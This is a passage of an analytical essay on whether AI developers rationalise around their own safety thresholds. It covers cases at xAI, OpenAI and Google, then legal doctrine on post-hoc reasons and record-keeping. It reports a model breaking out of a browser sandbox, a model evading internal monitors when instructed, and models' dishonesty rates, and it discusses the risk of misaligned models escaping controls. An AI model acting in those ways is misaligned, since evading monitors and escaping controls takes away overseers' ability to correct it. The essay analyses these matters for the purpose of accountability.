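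xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) states that the company measured safety-relevant behaviour "in line with" its framework. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* compares the card's dishonesty rates with 43 percent for the earlier Grok 4.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
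| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |

Grok 4.1 narrowly passed with a score of 49 percent. MASK has 1,000 questions, so if xAI used all of them, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Another set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. The scores of 71.9 percent and 63 percent are clearly over the limit, even allowing for a similar margin of error.

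xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote in December to comply with California's new law, kept the limit in the same words. It still made no exception for coding models, or for models running without reasoning. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was using "a modified version" of MASK. There may be good technical reasons to modify a test, but 50 percent on the new version need not mean the same as 50 percent on the old one.

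### OpenAI and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI's case is about how to interpret a rule. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

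One of the requirements that came with a High rating concerned misalignment, which means a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend. A model that is good at hacking might escape the controls on it inside the company, where staff often give models wide access. In a note near the end of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous about when it required safeguards against misalignment. Readers might think that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed them before internal deployment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it.

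The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, but in a different place.

| | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of "in conjunction with" | Describes a risk: a model that also has long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's controls and undermine its handling of all other risks | Sets a condition: OpenAI needs the safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
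| Safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI must have them for large-scale internal deployment of any model rated High in cybersecurity | OpenAI does not need them for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Report on misalignment safeguards | OpenAI must produce one for any model rated High or Critical in a tracked category | OpenAI describes its internal monitoring as not adequate for such a report |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense. Safeguards exist to deal with risks, so if the risk arises only when a model has both abilities, the safeguards could reasonably be required only then. The phrase was also in the framework almost ten months before the release, so the company did not invent the connection for this model.

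But the wording favours the critics. The framework lists risks in one column and safeguards in another, and the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. The requirement for a report is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It appears in the framework's entry on long-range autonomy, but a High rating in any tracked category triggers it, whether or not the model is autonomous.

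The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have written the report and argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy to be dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to decide whether the evidence was good enough. Under the February reading, the same claim instead became a reason why the safeguards were not needed at all.

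OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some results in its card suggested considerable autonomy. The model completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model kept making progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

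OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the ability. If it had taken the cautious approach to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore Californian law. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and the company's answer in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. An OpenAI spokesperson was "confident in our compliance" and said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. The spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organisation,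 replied that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Gallagher noted that two other writers on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, had also concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher added that no independent body existed to settle such disputes before a release. A ruling would have been useful because the disagreement was narrow. Both sides had the same text and accepted that the model was High in cybersecurity.

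OpenAI has since kept to its reading of the framework. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the framework required internal safeguards because of Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This consistency counts only slightly in OpenAI's favour, because the company had rated Astra Critical, the level above High, and the framework requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, whether or not it is autonomous.

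### Google and the updated Deep Think

There is less public evidence about Google, and this account relies on Gallagher. According to her, Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

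The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown the update could launch safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher took this to suggest that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that for seven days people had been using a model whose evaluations Google had not published.

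That inference is plausible but unproven, since two releases a week apart may not use the same model. The jump in scores also does not show that the model was new, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score much higher than the ordinary version of the same model.

But this may not matter under the wording that Gallagher quotes. The rule depends on whether performance rose materially, not on whether the underlying model changed, so Google's first answer did not address it. The second answer did, because if Google carried out new evaluations, it may have done what its framework required. In that case, Google probably complied with its testing rule but left outsiders unable to check the tests. It also would not have needed to argue that the old evaluations still applied, so it is odd that the spokesperson gave that argument first.

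### When developers declared a costly threshold

In two of these cases, the developer was also cautious about the same model. Anthropic described switching on ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional", because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections but had not established that it did. OpenAI did much the same when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High. Both companies accepted extra safeguards that they could have avoided by claiming more certainty than they had. Neither began by denying that its model had reached the threshold, which counts against the view that developers always find a way round an inconvenient one.

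The most consequential example so far is OpenAI's Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests. Astra was not yet on sale, and outsiders could hardly have discovered the result on their own. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including training and evaluation, for risky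 actions. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other jobs involving Astra. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

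On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, the company built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected web browser and take control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now sufficient and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

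Some of this would probably have happened without the framework. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident exposed weaknesses in the environments where OpenAI trained and tested its models. In August OpenAI presented the slowdown as a response to both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The rating's effect is easier to see in OpenAI's monitoring, which the company said it extended to all of Astra's work with tools once it determined on 7 August that the model might be Critical.

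It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its rule exactly. The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra and continued the parts that met the new requirements. One defence is that the halt applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it was specifying them as it went. Another is that in August OpenAI had not found Astra to be Critical, but had only failed to rule it out. But in February it had treated a model that might be High as if it were High, and the same approach in August would have meant treating Astra as Critical from the first day. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In mid-August 2026 it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, so it was working out what the Critical standard required when it already had a model that might be Critical.

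Rating a model as possibly too good at hacking has drawbacks for the company, but it also advertises how capable the model is, and many customers want a model that can find flaws in their own software. The paused training is therefore better evidence of restraint than the rating, and so are the unflattering results that OpenAI published at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

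### What can we conclude about motive?

The public record does not show whether Anthropic revised its rules honestly or rationalised unconsciously. The company published the change and gave a reason that people can debate on its merits. It would help a great deal to know when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, and how its security compared with the old standard on that date. If the company already met the old standard, it had little to gain from relaxing it for this release. If it did not, the suspicion of bias would be much stronger, though a late review could still have been honest. The ASL-4 promise gives less ground for suspicion, because Anthropic seems to have dropped it well before it had results from this model.

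The xAI record supports the firmest conclusion, though it concerns the limit's influence more than the company's motives. The limit did not determine whether xAI released a model. The company released a coding model far above the limit, then a general-purpose model that was also above it in one of its two modes. The excuse about coding could not apply to the second model. This might not be rationalisation. People who rationalise usually feel some need to get round a rule, and nothing in the two model cards suggests that anyone at xAI compared the results with the limit. That omission could equally be due to neglect or to a deliberate decision not to draw attention to the breach.

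OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex may be sincere, since the link between hacking ability and autonomy was in the framework long before the model existed. But nobody outside the company can tell when OpenAI began to read that link as a limit on its duties. Drafts or committee notes from early 2025 could show that the people who wrote the framework meant it that way. Without them, readers have only OpenAI's own description of its past intentions, published on the day those intentions became useful. Hindsight can distort such a description even when the company is honest.

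There is too little evidence to judge Google's motive. The spokesperson's answers could have changed because the company was shifting its defence, or because the spokesperson did not at first know what the safety team had done. Dated evaluation reports for the February update would probably show which explanation is right.

Astra shows that an unwelcome finding can change what a developer does, at least when a serious security incident is also a reason for the change. It is not evidence of how honest OpenAI's reasoning was in February, because the same company can follow one rule faithfully and rationalise ignoring another.

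We also can't tell from these cases how often developers rationalise. Watchdogs found most of the exceptions by comparing published documents, and OpenAI announced the Astra pause itself. If a company quietly dropped a model because it failed a test, or decided that a rule did not cover an internal system and never tested it, there may be nothing for outsiders to find.

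## How do courts treat reasons given after a decision?

When people or public bodies explain their decisions late, courts use two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is about evidence, and it applies when witnesses disagree about what happened or what someone was thinking. Judges then usually trust records made at the time more than later testimony. The second is about justification. In some areas of law, a public body must defend a decision with the reasons it gave when it acted, and judges will disregard better reasons it offers later.

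Suppose a city refuses a café's licence and states only that the application arrived late. When the café sues, the city produces a genuine email from the week of the refusal in which the official in charge also called the kitchen unsafe. The email is good evidence that the official was worried about the kitchen. But the city did not give safety as its reason, so a court applying the rule about justification would not uphold the refusal on that ground.

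### Why judges prefer records to memories

In *United States v. Gypsum Co* (1948), people accused of using patent licences to control prices in the gypsum board industry denied acting together. The U.S. Supreme Court gave their denials little weight where documents contradicted them, and overturned the trial judge's finding that there had been no common plan.

The English judge Leggatt (2013), in *Evidence based on recollection*, a much-quoted part of the judgment in *Gestmin v. Credit Suisse*, used psychology to defend a similar preference. He argued that memory of past beliefs is especially unreliable because people revise it to fit what they believe now. Preparing for a trial makes this worse. A lawyer drafts the witness's statement, often years after the events, and the witness rereads it along with documents they may never have seen at the time. By the trial, the witness may be remembering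 the paperwork rather than the events. Leggatt therefore advised judges in commercial cases to place "little if any reliance" on witnesses' memories of meetings and conversations, even when the witnesses are honest and confident. He still thought cross-examination was useful, mainly for testing the documents and learning about a witness's motives and working habits.

Other judges have resisted turning this advice into a rule. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019) reports Judge Gore's warning that *Gestmin* did not state a legal principle, and that Leggatt had heard no expert evidence about memory.

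Popplewell (2023), another English judge, points out in the lecture *Judging Truth from Memory* that someone who writes a note the morning after a meeting has already interpreted what they heard. If they went in hoping for agreement, they may have taken an ambiguous answer as a yes and will record it as one. A manager who asks an employee to write up "the meeting in which the other side agreed" makes this more likely. If colleagues later refresh their memories from the note, five witnesses may give the same mistaken account because they all read the same note.

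A sincere memo written on the day of a release decision can be biased in the same way. It is good evidence of how the team explained the decision to itself, but it does little to show that the team weighed the test results fairly.

The recent English case *Jaffe v Greybull* involved a note of this kind. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes two "patently honest and truthful" witnesses who disagreed about what someone had said at a meeting eight years earlier. One had written a supporting note within a day of the meeting. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the judge did not treat the note as decisive and tested it against other evidence.

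Prompt records are still much better than late ones. Popplewell points out that people forget fastest soon after an event. In a nineteenth-century experiment with nonsense syllables, retention fell to 44 percent after an hour and 33 percent after a day, but was still 21 percent after a month. People remember real events better, but in surveys about the attacks of 11 September 2001, forgetting was also rapid in the first year and then levelled off. An AI developer that reconstructs its reasons for a risk report several months later may already have forgotten much of the detail.

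Judges can also draw conclusions from a missing document. 33 Bedford Row's *The importance of contemporary documents* quotes a judgment that sets two conditions for this. The document would probably have existed if the witness's account were correct, and the side relying on the witness must be responsible for failing to produce it. An AI developer that routinely writes up its threshold decisions would therefore be under more pressure to explain a missing record than one that never writes anything down, which gives developers an incentive not to keep records.

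### The *Chenery* rule

The American rule on reasons given after a decision comes from a dispute over shares. In the late 1930s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was supervising the reorganisation of Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utility companies. While the SEC considered successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company.

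The SEC refused to let the managers convert these shares as other investors could, and required them to give them up for what they had paid plus interest. It based this decision on principles it believed courts had already established for people in positions of trust, and did not find that the managers had been dishonest.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court majority found that the SEC had based an order on a misreading of the law. Courts had never barred managers from buying their company's shares merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency knew from long experience of reorganisations how much power managers had over the timing and terms. The majority accepted that the SEC could take such dangers into account, but the agency had not relied on them when it made the order. The Court had to judge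 the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

The justices were mainly concerned with who was entitled to decide, and were not accusing anyone of inventing an excuse. When a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court normally upholds it, because sending the case back would be wasteful. But Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to decide what was fair to investors. Judges who upheld the order on a policy the SEC had never adopted would have been making the policy themselves. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts also uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated, so this strictness towards agencies is unusual.

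*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) applied the rule to a decision that came with almost no reasons. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he did not explain why he thought there was none. After residents sued, the government offered sworn statements from officials, which the Supreme Court dismissed as "post hoc" rationalisations. It sent the case back to the trial judge to review everything the Secretary had before him when he decided. If that material did not explain the decision, the judge could question the officials.

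In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether an agency's reason supported its whole decision. The road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the entire requirement after concluding that automatic seatbelts would not protect people well. The Court objected that this was a reason to stop accepting the seatbelts, but not to give up on airbags, which the agency itself had considered effective. Similarly, a developer that finds a fault in one of its hacking tests has a reason to replace the test, but not yet a reason to drop the safeguards that depend on it.

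### Explaining the old decision or making a new one

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court set out two ways an agency can recover when its reasons for a decision fall short. The case was about DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended it on the sole ground that the Attorney General considered it unlawful.

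In April 2018 a federal judge in Washington found this explanation inadequate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Trustees of Princeton University v. United States of America* (2018) recounts that the judge gave the department 90 days to repair it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memo that left the original decision in place and gave three reasons for it. She repeated that DACA was unlawful, and added that it was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy grounds for ending it, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law.

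The U.S. Supreme Court held that Nielsen had been free to choose between the following routes, but not to combine them.

| | Explain the original decision | Decide afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the agency may use | Only those it gave at the time, in more detail | Any, including new ones |
| What it must do | Show its reasoning at the time of the decision | Follow the procedure for a new decision |
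| Example | Nielsen's memo on DACA, 2018 | The SEC's second order in *Chenery*, 1945 |

Because Nielsen had chosen to defend Duke's decision, she could use only Duke's reason, so the Court ignored the other two reasons she gave. It then ruled against the department because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits. The department argued that it had good grounds for treating the two as linked. The Court replied that even a valid reason for linking them would not show that the department had considered separating them.

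Justice Kavanaugh dissented on this point, arguing that the rule should restrict only what lawyers argue in court, not what the head of an agency writes in an official memo. Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* notes that he found Nielsen's explanation reasonable. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The majority's view seems better for safety decisions too, since a chief executive can rationalise as easily as a lawyer or a press officer.

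### When a reason was on file but was not the real one

The *Chenery* rule offers little protection against officials who prepare a false reason in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. In March 2018 he announced that he was adding the question because the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Justice Department had in fact made that request, in a letter he received three months before his decision.

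The internal documents showed a different history. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it, but thought his job as director was to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. Ross himself eventually contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter asking Commerce for the data, and the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting it.

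The Court found that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back, although it considered the choice to ask about citizenship reasonable in itself. It stressed that officials may arrive with firm preferences, look for legal support for them, and have unstated political motives. It objected because Ross's only stated reason seemed to have played no real part in his decision.

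This is the knowing fabrication described earlier, and everything would have seemed in order even with a perfect timestamp on the letter. The challengers exposed the problem only because they obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Courts rarely allow that, because they normally refuse to investigate officials' private thinking without a strong showing of bad faith, an exception that comes from *Overton Park*. In this case, the government itself prompted the inquiry by filing a supplementary memo which revealed that Ross had been considering the question for some time.

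Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he warned that opponents can easily allege pretext. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes Justice Alito, who denied that federal judges had any authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons". These objections have some force, because most large decisions have several motives and a hostile reader can find a suspicious email in almost any archive. But the evidence in this case showed much more than mixed motives.

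### The English rule

English courts reach similar results more flexibly. The main authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), which lawyers often date to 1996, when the law reports published it. A man who had moved from Greece asked the council for housing as a homeless person. According to a case summary, *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, the council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply and turned him down. After he went to court, a housing officer gave a different reason, swearing that the council had in fact refused him because he had accommodation available in Greece.

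The Court of Appeal refused to consider the new reason and quashed the decision. Lord Justice Hutchison accepted that a public body may sometimes use later evidence to clarify its reasons, for instance to correct a typing error or explain an unclear phrase. It may not normally use such evidence to replace them. He was concerned that a more lenient rule would encourage careless decisions and force courts to cross-examine officials to find out whether the "true" reasons were second thoughts.

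The officer in *Ermakov* lost even though he may have been telling the truth about what he had been thinking. As well as catching rationalisation, the rule therefore holds honest officials to what they wrote, so that the person affected can rely on it.

The rule is much weaker where a public body had no duty to give reasons. Westminster had such a duty under the Housing Act 1985. But five months before the Westminster ruling, in *Regina v Kensington and Chelsea London Borough Council Ex Parte Grillo*, the Court of Appeal had held that local authorities have no general duty to explain their decisions. Where no specific duty applies, an authority has more room to choose a reason later if it says nothing at the time than if it explains its decision voluntarily.

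### Shifting explanations in employment cases

Similarly, American employers can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, but they may not do so because of the person's race, sex or age. Once an employee makes an initial case of discrimination, the employer has to state a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee can try to show that it is a pretext.

In an employment case, judges hear a reason the employer gives after the decision, but it can count against the employer if it differs from an earlier explanation. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the company's different explanations at different times for not hiring an applicant were themselves evidence of pretext. Under *Chenery*, by contrast, judges set an agency's late reason aside.

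Showing that an employer's explanation is false does not prove discrimination, because people lie for many reasons. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's explanation but thought the dismissal might have been motivated by personal dislike rather than race. The Supreme Court held that a false explanation allows a finding of discrimination but does not require one.

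In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employer found a good reason for a dismissal only after making it. A newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old employee and learned during her age discrimination case that she had copied confidential documents. It argued that it would have dismissed her for this anyway. The Supreme Court answered that the newspaper could not have acted on something it did not know, although the discovery could reduce what she recovered. This is much the same position as that of the company in the earlier example, which launches on instinct and only later learns that its model was harmless.

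### Does sending a decision back change anything?

Critics have argued since 1943 that the *Chenery* rule mainly improves the wording of agencies' explanations. Justice Black, dissenting in that case, wrote that the Court could make the SEC "use more words" but that he could not see how they would clarify anything. The SEC's response supported his view. The D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* records that the SEC heard no new evidence after the case came back and confirmed its earlier order in February 1945.

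In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result on the SEC's new reasons. Justice Jackson protested that the Court was approving the "identical administrative order" it had earlier rejected, and that judicial review had become a "hopeless formality". Justice Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion, joined him. Jackson also mocked the majority for deferring to the agency's accumulated experience with a problem that the majority itself said the agency had never faced.

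The SEC's new reasons were better, though. It now explained that managers who were buying shares cheaply had an interest in keeping the price low, which could influence their decisions "even though subconsciously". It thought nobody could reliably prove that no harm was done in such cases, so it judged the conflict of interest rather than the managers' good faith. This is a sensible response to unconscious bias, and the SEC had not explained it clearly in 1941.

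Other famous cases ended differently. After *Overton Park*, the Secretary reconsidered and in 1973 refused to approve the route, and the motorway never went through the park. After *State Farm*, the government brought back the requirement for automatic restraints in 1984, to be dropped only if enough states made seatbelts compulsory. The Department of Homeland Security had not completed a new decision to end DACA when the presidency changed hands in 2021. The government gave up on the citizenship question within weeks, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this probably made the remaining challenges moot.

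Delay partly explains the outcome in some of these cases, since the census had a printing deadline and DACA outlasted the president who tried to end it. Famous cases are also a poor sample. The best-known wider evidence comes from the legal scholars Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, who followed cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies. In a 1990 article, they reported that about 40 percent led to major changes in the challengers' favour, so sending a case back is more than a formality. The rest are harder to interpret, because an agency that reaches the same result again may have rationalised it or may have been right the first time.

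The majority in *Regents* defended the rule on other grounds. It argued that people affected by a decision can respond to it properly only if they know the reasons in time. The rule also makes the public more confident that the reasons are not just convenient in court, and it spares judges from chasing "a moving target". Officials who know that late reasons will not count also have to look for good ones before they act, which is when Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability works best. Doing so may lead to better decisions that nobody challenges, a benefit that studies of returned cases cannot measure.

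The rule seems worth having for its effect on officials before they decide, even if many reconsiderations change nothing. The critics are right that it cannot make an unwilling agency change its decision. The delay can also be long, as with the SEC, whose first order dates from 1941 and the final ruling from 1947.

### What carries over to a private company

An AI developer does not fall under the *Chenery* rule merely because its decisions affect the public. It can usually release a model without giving reasons, or give new ones later, unless a law, a contract or its own policy requires otherwise. Some AI laws now impose such duties. A contract with a large customer could also, for example, require the developer to state its grounds for each release and to treat any change of grounds as a new decision. A duty set only by the developer's own policy is the weakest, because the developer can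 usually amend the policy.

The original argument for the rule does not apply to AI developers either. The 1943 majority wanted to keep judges from taking over a choice that Congress had given to an agency, and no legislature has given developers that kind of authority. The arguments from *Regents* apply much better, because outsiders assessing a release also need to know the reasons in time and struggle when the reasons keep changing.

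Courts' preference for contemporaneous records already applies to companies. If someone sues a developer over a release, the court can compare executives' testimony with what staff wrote at the time, provided that nobody has backdated or deleted those records. The developer's internal messages may matter more than its system card, as internal messages did in Ross's case.

A developer could also adopt the choice in *Regents* voluntarily. It would record its reasons at release and label anything it added later as either a fuller explanation of those reasons or a new decision, with its own date and approval. Google's spokesperson gave two answers about the Deep Think update, which a lawyer in an employment case would call a shifting explanation. A statement of reasons from launch day would have shown which evaluations Google had relied on.

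*Chenery* would have done less to settle the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI gave its reading of the disputed rule on the day of the release. A court applying *Chenery* would have let OpenAI rely on that reading and then asked whether it was correct, but no court had that role.

Companies also have no equivalent of a court sending a decision back to an agency. The court can set aside the agency's order while the agency reconsiders. A developer that finds its reasons inadequate can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

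## How can a record prove when it was made?

Judges prefer records made at the time, but anyone can type an old date at the top of a new document. People in business have often had money to gain by backdating, and most of the rules regulators use to prevent it rely on deadlines and inspections. Cryptography is a stronger method because it lets outsiders check a document's date without trusting the company that wrote it.

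### Choosing the accounting after seeing the price

Suppose an airline worries that fuel will cost more next year. It signs a contract that pays out if the oil price rises and costs the airline money if the price falls. Normally the airline must include any gain or loss on the contract in its profits straight away. But if the contract counts as a hedge, meaning protection against a specific risk, the airline can keep most of the gain or loss out of its profits until it uses the fuel.

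An airline that could choose between these treatments at the end of the year would always pick the flattering one. If the contract lost £10 million, the airline would call it a hedge and postpone the loss, and if it gained £10 million, the airline would call it an investment and report the profit at once. Either way, it could write a plausible memo saying that this had been its intention from the start.

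IFRS 9, the IFRS Foundation's accounting standard for financial instruments, prevents this by requiring the company to document a hedge when it begins. The company must identify the contract, the item it protects and the risk, and explain how it will assess whether the hedge works. It can drop the treatment later only if the hedge stops meeting the criteria, not for convenience.

American rules are similar. Deloitte's *Hedge Designation Documentation* quotes the US standard-setter's explanation that without a record from the start, a company could pick the hedged item or the test of effectiveness afterwards "to achieve a desired accounting result".

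The American rules also require such a record to be exact. A company may hedge the first 15,000 units it sells in a quarter, but not the last 15,000, because nobody can tell which units are the last until the quarter is over. The company must also document each hedge separately, because a general hedging policy is not enough. An AI developer's safety framework is like that general policy. To meet a similar standard, the developer would need a separate decision rule for each model, precise enough that nobody could reinterpret it once the results were in.

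A 2017 reform lets American companies finish some of a hedge's initial calculations later, as long as they use information from the start of the hedge. This seems a sensible compromise, and a developer could also commit to its test and its limit on the first day and complete the supporting analysis afterwards.

A company that fails to document a hedge loses the favourable treatment, even if it sincerely intended the contract as one. This gives companies a strong reason to keep records, whereas the courts' approach to missing documents can discourage them from doing so. A developer's policy could work the same way if it barred the release of any model without a dated decision rule.

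### Closing the file in audits and drug manufacturing

A company required to write a document in January can still write it in December and date it January. Auditors are meant to catch this, and they must follow strict rules about their own records.

*AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires auditors to complete their procedures and obtain enough evidence before they release their report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file. After that they may not delete anything, and they must label any addition with its date, its author's name and the reason for it. The limit used to be 45 days. CPA Practice Advisor's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* reports that the PCAOB expected the shorter limit to reduce the opportunity for improper changes.

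The regulator's original reasoning, in PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004), was that records auditors add long after an audit are likely to be worse, because memories fade and staff leave. The regulator first proposed to presume that auditors had not done any work they had not documented, unless they could prove otherwise. It dropped the presumption after objections about the effect on court cases, but auditors with a gap in their file must still show by other persuasive evidence that they did the work, and a spoken explanation alone is not enough.

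Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions, and a team member who disagrees with a conclusion should record the disagreement. These requirements probably guard against rationalisation better than the deadline does, because auditors can complete an authentic file on time and still leave out everything inconvenient.

However, according to the 2004 explanation, auditors need not keep preliminary views based on incomplete information, or information that at first seemed contradictory if they later found it to be wrong or incomplete and resolved the problem. This avoids a lot of pointless paperwork, but it could hide the step that an outsider needs to see. In the earlier hacking example, staff who had decided that the tasks were too easy could treat the score of 68 percent as a resolved problem and leave it out. An AI developer should keep the score,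 along with its reasons for discounting it.

Drug manufacturers have even less time, because US regulations require them to document production steps "at the time of performance". For electronic records, the regulations call for an audit trail, a computer-generated log of who created, changed or deleted something and when, which must not hide the earlier version. The Food and Drug Administration's 2018 guidance also rules out writing results on scraps of paper, copying them into a laboratory notebook and throwing the scraps away. Even if the notebook were accurate, the scientist could have chosen which results to copy.

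AI developers could easily apply this approach to automated tests, because the software can log every attempt and score as it happens. It is harder to apply to a committee's reasoning, which someone has to write down.

### What happened with backdated stock options

The best evidence on how much deadlines matter comes from stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, which is usually the market price on the day the company grants it. The lower that price, the more the option is worth.

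Suppose a company's shares fall from $50 to $40 in early March and return to $50 by the end of the month. If the board awards an executive 100,000 options on 31 March but backdates them to the day of the lowest price, the executive starts with a gain of $1 million. The company could have openly set an exercise price of $40, but the accounting rules of the time would have required it to record an expense. It might also have lost a tax deduction and annoyed its shareholders.

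Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, examined 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002, focusing on 1,668 that did not follow a regular annual schedule. After adjusting for movements that a standard model would predict, he found that the companies' shares fell by an average of 3 percent in the 30 trading days before these grants. They rose by 2 percent in the ten days after the grants and by almost another 2 percent in the following twenty.

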